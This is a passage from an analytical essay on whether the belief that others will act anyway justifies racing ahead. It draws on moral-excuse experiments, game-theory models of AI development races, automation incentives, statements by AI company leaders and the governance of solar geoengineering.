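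The two sets of findings may be compatible. "Somewhat inappropriate" is a mild judgment, and the Amsterdam traders could watch the donations disappear, trade after trade, whatever they did. People might resist the excuse more if the norm were stronger, or if they made a single decision in private, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested directly. Neither finding is reassuring about automation, because there is no strong norm against building software that replaces workers. Few people would refuse to work with an engineer because he builds it.

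All these experiments involved small sums, anonymous choices and harms that most participants would never see. An engineer deciding whether to take a job has weeks to think, a reputation to consider and a salary many thousands of times larger than the traders' profits. The extra money makes the excuse more tempting, but the extra time and publicity may make it harder to believe. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many engineers would act on the excuse, but better evidence that ordinary people who dislike causing a harm will often cause it once they expect others to do so anyway.

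### Whether it is enough to hear the excuse

The experiments so far changed participants' situation, or at least their information about it. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, changed only the wording. They gave 2,369 people, chosen to be representative of the German population, three choices between a cheap product and a cleaner one: a flight or a train from Munich to Paris, apples from New Zealand or from Germany, and an ordinary or an organic cotton T-shirt. Participants did not receive the products. Choosing the cheap one could earn them the price difference in cash, and choosing the cleaner one could lead to a donation that reduced carbon emissions. A random fifth of participants had one of their choices carried out.

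Some people also read an excuse, which for the flight was that the plane would leave regardless and "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead." People who read this kind of excuse were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than those who read nothing extra. They were also 5.4 points more likely to choose the ordinary T-shirt, though that result was only marginally significant. The excuse had no clear effect on the choice of apples. Another group read that the seat might stay empty or the product might go to waste. This had about twice the effect, raising the share choosing the flight by 12 points.

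The excuse applied to the imaginary plane seat, which somebody else might take, but not to the real money, because nobody else could cancel the participant's donation. If the excuse changed people's choices, it did so even though it didn't apply to their real decision.

The replacement excuse may have had no effect, however. Another group had read plain facts about the situation, such as that tickets were still available and that other people faced the same choice. Holzmann's dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), includes an updated version of the study, in which only the excuse about waste differed significantly in its effect from those facts. Hearing that someone else will do it seems to have a weak effect, if any, compared with being in a market where someone else visibly does.

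Holzmann also tested whether people become more supportive of a rule that binds everyone when they know that others can undo their restraint. In another of his experiments, participants could buy up to two products that earned them money but caused carbon emissions. Some were the only buyer, while others shared the market with a second buyer, who could buy whatever the first one left. Total purchases were higher in the shared market, mainly because second buyers bought what was left. First buyers don't seem to have bought more because they expected this, so they mostly didn't use the excuse that someone else would buy the products anyway, even though it would have been true.

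All participants then voted on a carbon price that would apply to every buyer. Support was about 5 percentage points lower in the shared market when the revenue would go into the general state budget, even though people have an obvious reason to vote for a price when others can cancel their restraint. Support did not differ significantly between markets when the revenue would go to the participants or to environmental projects. Holzmann tentatively suggests that people who expected the price to work well thought it unfair to shut others out of buying.

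## How a race feeds on what each racer expects of the others

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages, and American intelligence officers expected him to have hundreds within a few years. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown he had very few. The United States built about a thousand anyway, and the Soviet Union then built even more. By the 1970s each government could point to the other's missiles as proof that it had been right to build its own.

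The traders in the Amsterdam experiment could truthfully say that others would make any trade they refused. People in a race can say much the same, and they make it truer by acting on it. When an AI company hires faster and releases models sooner because it expects its rivals to, the rivals see the speed but can't tell whether the company is racing out of fear or because it wants to win. After a few rounds, everyone has plenty of evidence that the others won't stop, but no evidence about whether they would have stopped if they had trusted one another.

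### Two games that look alike from outside

Suppose two developers each have to choose between holding back and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer who is choosing:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The two developers are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and to race if it doesn't. If the other holds back, a developer earns 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If the other races, it earns 2 by racing and nothing by holding back.

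If a developer thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns 4*p* on average and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when 4*p* is more than *p* + 2, so the developer must think the other is more than 2/3 likely to hold back.

Now suppose each developer starts out 80 percent confident that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. Then a famous executive announces that nobody can stop this technology, and their confidence falls to 60 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back. The executive's prediction comes true although nothing about the technology or its value has changed. This can happen even if neither developer believes the announcement, as long as each suspects that the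 other does.

If racing against a developer who holds back earns 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then earns more whatever the other developer does: 5 rather than 4 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. The executive's announcement can't cause the race, because the developers would have raced without it. Reassurance can't prevent the race either, because a developer who is certain that the other will hold back still earns more by racing.

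Both would still prefer 4 to 2, so both have a reason to want somebody to change the payoffs. A fine of 1.5 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, and a fine of 2.5 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other developer does. Repetition can also help. If the developers expect to face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to race forever once the other does. A developer that races then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so neither gains overall by racing as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat won't work if the winner of a single round takes everything, which many people expect of the most advanced AI.

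Seeing two developers race doesn't reveal which of these games they are in. "They will race whatever we do" is a claim about the other side's payoffs, and seeing the other side race now is poor evidence for it.

### Which game AI developers are in

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, noticed that people who call AI an arms race seldom check whether the payoffs fit. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, begins with an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs one unit, and a side with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each side loses ten units. If that chance is 50 percent, the race becomes an assurance game, in which each side does best by making the same choice as the other. A side that builds alone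 loses one unit on average, whereas neither side loses anything if both hold back. If the other side builds, joining in loses six units on average and holding back loses ten.

With her numbers, the change happens once the chance of disaster passes 45 percent, and above 90 percent neither side should build, regardless of what the other does. She made the numbers up, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of some research. If extinction counts as a loss of a thousand units, the 45 percent threshold drops below 1 percent, but the 90 percent threshold stays the same because a second builder adds no danger in her game. High stakes therefore give the two sides a very good reason to hold back together, but hardly any reason for one to do so alone.

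A second racer does add to the danger in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026). The paper examines when a country would find it in its own interest to join a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant thinking. Two countries each decide once whether to pause or race. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe win is worth 1, and in the most hostile version losing to the rival is worth 0. The key quantity is how bad the catastrophe would be on the same scale.

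Take two evenly matched countries in the most hostile version, with luck playing only a small part. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | When a country does better by pausing |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Never |
| 2 | If it thinks the other will pause with probability above 79% |
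| 3 | Above 48% |
| 5 | Above 20% |
| Above 8.9 | Always |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, and in an assurance game if it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad. For a leader who puts the figure at five, pausing is worthwhile if they see at least a one in five chance that the rival will pause too. Above 8.9, pausing is worthwhile even against a rival who races, because the cautious country still has a small chance of winning, and that chance lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent.

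Both thresholds fall when losing is less bad, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning. In some cases where one country has a clear lead, the leader prefers to pause but the country behind prefers to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues show that the usual objection to a moratorium, that each country would always gain by breaking it, depends on assumptions people can reasonably reject, but they don't show that countries would agree to one. In their model, a country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence, which sounds more like patient development than an indefinite halt. The model includes only two countries, and neither has to check whether the other is cheating. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less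 room for a moratorium.

They also argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023. But a government may not share the public's worry. Donald Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. That is a reason to look carefully at how they chose their evidence, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

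Grace found that moving slowly can be best even when the rival is certain to race. In one of her examples, AI not aligned with human aims has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of any safety work one side does also helps the other. A side that puts all its effort into safety gives up its chance of winning but gets its rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the lost chance. The result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work, and Grace says her models probably aren't very good. Still, the example sounds like one where anybody would race, which suggests that intuition is a bad guide here.

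It also matters whose payoffs go into the table. In her *Time* article *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Grace pointed out that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' investors and researchers may care a great deal. The companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the public would be better off had neither entered the race. She thinks talk of an arms race helps people who already want to race.

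### Firms that lay off one another's customers

Most of these models concern a disaster that AI itself causes. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a different kind of trap, which full automation of work could create and which involves only ordinary profits. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but workers are also customers, so every firm in the market loses sales when that worker spends less.

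Suppose ten firms share a market. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30 a day, but the worker then spends $50 a day less on what the ten firms sell. The firm bears only a tenth of that loss, or $5, so it comes out $25 ahead. But if all ten firms replace a worker, each saves $30 and loses $50, so each ends up $20 worse off. If one firm refuses while the other nine go ahead, it does even worse, because it loses $45 from their layoffs and saves nothing.

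This is a prisoner's dilemma, so promises to hold back would not work, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise whether or not the others kept theirs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that every firm foresees the consequences exactly, and in their model the firms still automate. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. A monopolist would bear all of it, and so would stop automating at the right point.

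They then check which policies would change a firm's decision. A universal basic income, paid equally to everyone, would raise living standards but leave the gain from each layoff at $25. A tax on profits would shrink all profits in the same proportion, so the most profitable choice would stay the same. Retraining would help to the extent that displaced workers found new income. Of the policies they consider, only a tax on each automated task would solve the problem completely. In the example, the tax would be $45, the part of the damage that falls on other firms. A country that imposed such a tax alone might drive automation abroad, which would recreate the race between countries.

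The lost spending must exceed the savings for the firms to end up worse off than if none had automated. When the savings are larger, some automation benefits all the firms, but they still automate too much. In one illustration, where AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group. The basic model counts money that owners spend outside the market as lost, which overstates the damage to the economy as a whole. Allowing for owners who buy from the same firms reduces the excess automation but does not eliminate it in the cases Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider realistic. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for anyone to observe the effect.

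Barnett and colleagues could accept this explanation of why firms will automate. It is harder to reconcile with their confidence that the result will be good, because it describes a market in which everyone follows the incentives and both workers and owners lose. Under full automation, displaced workers would have no better-paid jobs to move to.

### Better us than someone less careful

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. In a later email Altman wrote that safety should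 be "a first-class requirement." He, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the emails, which came out in a lawsuit between the two men.

Within a few years, others wanted to improve on OpenAI too. Dario Amodei, who had led research there, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he recalled their thinking that if the technology was going to be so significant, "we really needed to get it right." Anthropic says it builds some of the most powerful models because, if such AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who don't. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started a third company, xAI, in 2023.

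Each new company gave the others one more competitor to worry about, though all these founders may have been sincere and some may have been right about their rivals. One commenter on the email archive argues that Google's DeepMind had no real competition until Musk backed OpenAI out of fear of Google, and that this dramatically intensified the race. We can't know what would have happened without OpenAI, but Google did rush out its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

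*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such races, which helps to show how a newcomer might change the danger. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

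Teams that don't know how capable they or their rivals are face a simple trade-off. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it would hate to see a rival succeed. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, and with *n* equal teams that happens one time in *n*. The more teams there are, the less each one's own precautions seem to matter to it. The two effects balance when

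*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The enmity *e* is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

With both μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. If two teams are only half as hostile, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a narrow lead takes fewer precautions to protect it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the same result could develop gradually, as each team relaxes its precautions slightly in response to the others.

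This model assumes that all teams are equally hostile and start with the same outlook, while defenders of the careful developer claim that one team is different. A team with low enmity would indeed take more precautions. But low enmity means not minding much if somebody else wins, and people who feel that way have little reason to enter a race. Anyone who founds a company so that Google won't get there first already has a good deal of enmity.

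A careful newcomer can lower the risk of disaster by winning in place of a careless developer, but it can also raise the risk by adding competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the newcomer a careless developer would build the technology with a 20 percent chance of disaster. The newcomer would run only a 10 percent risk and has an even chance of winning. If its arrival changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall to 15 percent. But if the extra competition makes both developers cut corners and adds more than 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises above 20 percent, even if the newcomer is still the more careful of the two. A careful developer therefore has to weigh both effects, and showing that it is more careful than its rivals is not enough.

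In her article for Time, Grace imagines a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking slowly. One person knows that the ice may break if anyone sprints, but thinks Bob might sprint and reasons, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob." Even if the sprinter is right about Bob, both of them would drown if the ice broke.

Careful developers can do some good that this picture leaves out, by publishing safety research, showing governments that certain rules are workable, and adopting standards that rivals feel pressure to copy. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions. Grace's example, in which safety work rescues a reckless rival, supports this part of the case, but the developer in it does good by giving up its chance of winning. OpenAI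 made a similar offer in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with another project and help it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. The promise covers only projects that share OpenAI's values and care about safety, so it would not apply to the reckless rival in Grace's example.

### Amodei's version in 2026

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest recent statement of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. He thinks stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that it was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast." If all the companies in democratic countries stopped,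 authoritarian countries would carry on, and he doesn't see how anyone could convince them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce an agreement.

These claims need different evidence. "Nearly as fast" is plausible for a company with several close rivals, though even a short delay has some value. The claim about authoritarian countries is that they would race even if they were sure democracies would hold back, which is a claim about their payoffs. Amodei takes seriously the possibility that AI could escape human control, and such an AI would threaten China's rulers as much as anyone. If they came to see the danger as he does, they might be in an assurance game, and the obstacle would be trust and verification. He could reply that they may not see it that way, and that a democracy would be reckless to assume they will. That is a good reason to be cautious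 about halting alone, but a weaker reason to give up on a mutual halt.

He also makes an exception that fits poorly with the rest of his argument. He thinks democracies could slow authoritarian countries down by "a few years" if they refused to sell them chips and the machines that make chips. Democracies could then use that lead to build AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards kept their own companies from racing one another. He calls this a slight moderation, but a few years is a long time in a field that changes from month to month. If governments can control the supply of chips well enough to delay a rival by years, they could also use that control to help enforce an agreement.

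The plan needs both export controls and common rules at home, because without the rules, competition between American companies would use up the lead that the controls had won. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed hard for chip controls and regulation, and that American policymakers have largely rejected both. He blames the money at stake, "literally trillions of dollars per year." Anthropic is competing for that money too. He ends the essay by saying that humanity's survival will depend on its character and determination. If determination can make a dangerous technology safe, it is hard to see why it couldn't also slow the technology down.

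### When careful people leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, doubts that careful people should work at these companies at all. In October 2026 he wrote an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He wrote that through "motivated reasoning" he had told himself that the risks were remote and that other people would find fixes in time.

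His confession is a reason to be more cautious about trusting the judgment of people who stay, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a belief can be both convenient and true. Someone who loves the work, is paid very well for it and concludes that the world needs them to continue should ask what evidence would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

An obvious objection to Bengio is that if everyone who cares about safety leaves, the people who remain will be less careful. The objection is serious when researchers leave one at a time, but weaker against a letter to a whole profession, since a company can't easily replace many of its best researchers at once. It also assumes that careful employees can change what their company does when it matters.

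In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. He accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). People had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff members who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

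The careful-developer claim is supposed to prepare for a situation in which a careful company finds that it cannot safely release its own strongest model. The case for having a cautious company at the frontier depends on that company being willing to stop when it sees danger, even if less cautious companies then pass it. If it continues because they would pass it, its caution affects the outcome only where being careful takes little extra time. A company that did stop would lose some influence over the technology, but it would also show its rivals and their governments that somebody is prepared to hold back first, which is the evidence they lack in an assurance game.

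### Senators and the genie

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need someone else to change the payoffs, and for American companies that mostly means Congress. Legislators can set fines, require licenses and negotiate with other countries, but they are unlikely to try if they believe the race can't be stopped. The argument that AI is inevitable can therefore do damage by influencing legislators, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has no effect on the companies themselves.

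Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about fifteen hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She found that industry witnesses kept saying that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values, and that senators took up these ideas. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle," an image Senator Cory Booker had used at an earlier hearing. Leach also noticed that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true if rules would slow American companies but not foreign ones, though witnesses should say so if that is what they mean.

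Leach concludes that the belief in inevitability led senators to treat a pause as unfeasible. Her evidence for this is thin because it comes from one senator, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, who said of experts' calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Booker's remark was about how far AI had already spread, and Leach quotes examples without counting how many senators held each view. She also can't show that industry witnesses gave Blumenthal the idea, since he could have reached it by watching the companies.

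Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush in which everybody was trying to get to the gold and there were no rules and few law enforcers. He was describing a lack of law, which a senator is unusually well placed to address. In September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license from an independent body to develop the most advanced AI models. He evidently thought that something could still be done, even if a pause was out of reach. Congress did not pass the licensing plan either.

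## How geoengineering has been held back, and by whom it has been tried

Solar geoengineering imitates large volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where the gas formed particles that reflected sunlight. The planet cooled by about 0.3 degrees Celsius for a couple of years, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions* web page, though other estimates go up to half a degree. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would release enough sulfur dioxide or other reflective material about 20 kilometers up to block around 1 percent of incoming sunlight.

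The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide would keep building up. If the flights stopped after several decades, most of the warming they had held off would arrive within a few years. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

Ocean fertilization, a different kind of geoengineering, removes carbon dioxide from the air. In large parts of the ocean, plankton have plenty of nutrients except iron. If a ship spreads iron there, the plankton multiply and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. Scientists ran about a dozen such experiments between 1993 and 2009. They usually got a bloom of plankton but could rarely show that much carbon had reached the deep ocean.

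### The free driver

Economists usually treat climate change as a free-rider problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country would like the others to do it. Solar geoengineering has nearly the opposite problem, which Weitzman (2015) called the free-driver problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. He put the cost of offsetting this century's expected warming at around $8 billion a year. A medium-sized economy could afford that, so a country that felt desperate could cool the whole planet without asking anyone.

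Suppose five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If the fifth country acts alone, they all get 1.5 degrees. Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which the majority needed depends on how much worse it is to cool too much than too little. If each degree of excess does three times as much damage as each degree of shortfall, the countries should add cooling only while at least three quarters of them want more. Four of the five want to go from 0 to 0.2 degrees, but only three want to go further, so they stop at 0.2, which is also the level that does the least total damage. He admitted that the result depends on very strong assumptions, and no international body uses such a rule.

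Weitzman also wrote that a country could do this "if unopposed", but it probably would be opposed. Other governments could impose sanctions, threaten the airfields, or even release gases that warm the planet again. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) concludes that the United States and China will decide whether large, rapid cooling happens. No other country could carry it out at scale over the objections of the rest, according to *New paper*, the announcement of the work by Harvard's Salata Institute. A secret program is also unlikely. A 2018 study, described in Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?*, found that other countries would probably notice, and that current technology would make the flights unreasonably costly. Few aircraft can carry a heavy load that high, so somebody would have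 to design and build a new fleet.

All this makes the free driver less frightening than it first seemed. It also means that very few actors could carry out geoengineering if the others held back.

### Who would collect the benefit

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, estimates the direct cost of solar geoengineering at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The benefit would be 100 to 10,000 times the cost. If people have forgone that much benefit because of the risks, the inevitability premise is doubtful.

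But no single actor would receive those trillions. AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country at only about $10 billion a year, which for the United States would be about 0.03% of its roughly $30 trillion economy. A government might easily forgo that much to avoid being blamed for the next failed monsoon in India. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for a similar price or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year and would like to keep their market, but AI Impacts thinks the gain to them would be marginal, and customers might turn against them.

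A private company also can't charge for cooling, because everyone on the planet gets it, including those who refuse to pay. The company needs a government to buy the cooling on behalf of the public, and so far no government has.

The global estimate also assumes that geoengineering is much less dangerous than letting climate change continue. That may be right, but opponents dispute it, and few of the outdoor tests that might help settle the question have taken place.

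### A taboo and its end

For a long time, scientists' reluctance to discuss geoengineering was the main restraint on it. Many climate scientists thought that discussing it would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. Scientific advisers had raised the idea of reflecting more sunlight with President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, and the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed putting sulfur into the stratosphere in 1974. Yet AI Impacts counted only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006.

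In August 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research into adding sulfur to the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Some colleagues had urged him not to publish it. He argued that governments' efforts to cut emissions had been grossly disappointing, and that cleaning up ordinary air pollution, which reflects sunlight, would make warming worse. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year on the subject.

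So an informal norm that had lasted for decades gave way within about three years once a scientist of Crutzen's standing broke it. No law supported the norm, and nobody needed equipment or permission to write a paper.

### The rules on paper

Nearly every country has joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. The United States signed the treaty in 1993, but the Senate never ratified it. In 2007 an American company called Planktos announced that it would fertilize the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands with iron and sell carbon credits. It ran out of money before it could start, but the plan alarmed many governments. In 2008 the treaty's members adopted a decision on ocean fertilization. As quoted by ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, it "requests Parties and urges other Governments" to make sure that nobody fertilizes the ocean until there is an adequate scientific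 basis and an effective global system of control. The decision exempts small scientific studies in coastal waters.

Within a year Germany, which had hosted the meeting, let a German and Indian team spread iron over about 300 square kilometers of the Southern Ocean, far from any coast. The environment ministry objected. The research ministry delayed the experiment for some weeks, ordered a review and then let it proceed.

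In 2010 the members extended the idea to every kind of geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. Under their decision, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, no such activity should go ahead until it has an adequate scientific justification and governments have considered the risks. The decision exempts small studies "in a controlled setting". Germany's environment agency interprets the decision as generally excluding the very smallest experiments, because it covers only activities that could affect biodiversity (Umweltbundesamt 2019).

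The 2010 decision, usually called a moratorium, has little legal force. Its text begins by inviting governments to consider guidance, and the treaty has no penalty for ignoring it. A later decision, in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, a United Nations record of treaty texts, notes that very few members had reported acting on it. The members reaffirmed the moratorium by consensus in 2024 and urged one another to implement it, according to ETC Group. They met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists some of the scientific topics they decided on, and geoengineering is not among them, so the 2024 position presumably stands.

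In 2013 the members of the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste in the ocean, adopted an amendment that would ban ocean fertilization except for genuine research with a permit. Unlike the biodiversity decisions, the amendment would bind the countries that accepted it. But it takes effect only after two thirds of the protocol's more than fifty members have accepted it, and by 2025 only about six had, so it is almost certainly still not in force. The United States has not ratified the protocol either.

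According to the EPA, no international framework governs research on solar geoengineering or its use. The government best placed to cool the planet alone is not a party to the treaties that come closest to forbidding it.

### Experiments that opponents stopped

Researchers proposed two well-known stratospheric projects after Crutzen's essay, and neither got as far as its outdoor test.

The first was SPICE, a publicly funded British project. In October 2011 its engineers planned to fly a balloon one kilometer above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 liters of water up a hose, to learn whether a much longer hose could one day carry particles to the stratosphere. More than fifty organizations objected, and the research council funding the project postponed the flight so that the team could consult the public. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, canceled the flight,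 citing the lack of any rules for such work and a patent application for similar technology by two people involved. The laboratory and computer work continued.

The second was SCoPEx, a Harvard project funded by the university and private donors. The team eventually wanted to release up to two kilograms of chalk-like dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They planned only an equipment test, without particles, over northern Sweden in June 2021. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to oppose it. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew in March 2021, and the project's own advisory committee recommended waiting. Harvard announced in 2024 that it would not go ahead with the project (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

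These tests were physically trivial. Either would have affected the upper atmosphere less than a single airliner does. Opponents worried about what the tests might lead to. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist who studies geoengineering, called the anxiety about "what they will lead to next and next and next" very well-founded.

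In April 2024, for example, a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, as a step toward brightening clouds over the ocean. According to the EPA, city officials shut the experiment down after 20 minutes, and the mayor said she had first heard of it from the news. The city council then voted to keep it from restarting. Reporters later obtained documents describing a possible next stage over 3,900 square miles of ocean. The secrecy probably hurt the researchers more than the spraying itself did.

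A lead scientist, a launch company, a university and a city council stopped these projects, mostly in response to a letter or pressure from a few dozen organizations. No court or international body stopped any of them. The result was a de facto moratorium, but it restrained only people who needed a launch site, a grant or a good reputation.

### The people who went ahead

In July 2012, two months after Watson gave up on SPICE, a fishing boat spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron sulfate in the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia. The village of Old Massett had borrowed about 2.5 million Canadian dollars to pay for it, hoping to bring back its salmon and sell carbon credits. Its adviser was Russ George, who had founded Planktos. The iron fed a plankton bloom visible from satellites. The public learned of the project three months later.

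Canadian officials investigated and searched the company's offices, and the company dismissed George in 2013. The village never got its carbon market. Many more salmon than usual returned to the region the next year, but nobody could tell whether the iron had helped. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment on that scale without permission, though oceanographers have since started raising money for new scientific trials.

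Make Sunsets, an American startup, took the same approach in the air. In 2022 its founder, Luke Iseman, launched balloons carrying sulfur dioxide from Mexico without asking anyone. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. Several outlets, including the broadcaster DW, reported this as a ban, but according to the EPA's page, last updated in August 2026, Mexico has not finalized any regulations. Even so, the announcement led the company to move to Nevada and California.

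Make Sunsets says it has released 213 balloons. It sells "cooling credits" for one gram of sulfur dioxide each, and claims that each gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. SRM360's *Make Sunsets*, an entry in a catalog of outdoor experiments, records more than 140 kilograms delivered as of an earlier count of about 160 balloons. That is about one part in 140 million of what Pinatubo released. Even if the company's claim is right, 140 kilograms would offset the warming from about two minutes of the world's carbon dioxide emissions for one year. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information from the company to decide whether clean-air law applied. The company has continued to release balloons, but Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

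Stardust is a much more serious enterprise. Two nuclear physicists who used to work for the Israeli government founded it with a third physicist in 2023. It has raised $75 million, including $60 million in a round announced in October 2025. It is developing its own reflective particle and equipment to spread the particles from aircraft and track them. It says it is doing research and development, not deployment, and that humanity may need an emergency brake. Campaigners at the Center for International Environmental Law said the company would start outdoor experiments in April 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. Stardust wants governments as its customers and has hired lobbyists in Washington. Hiar (2026) writes in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* that Stardust's investors are betting the world will soon be so hot that governments will pay.

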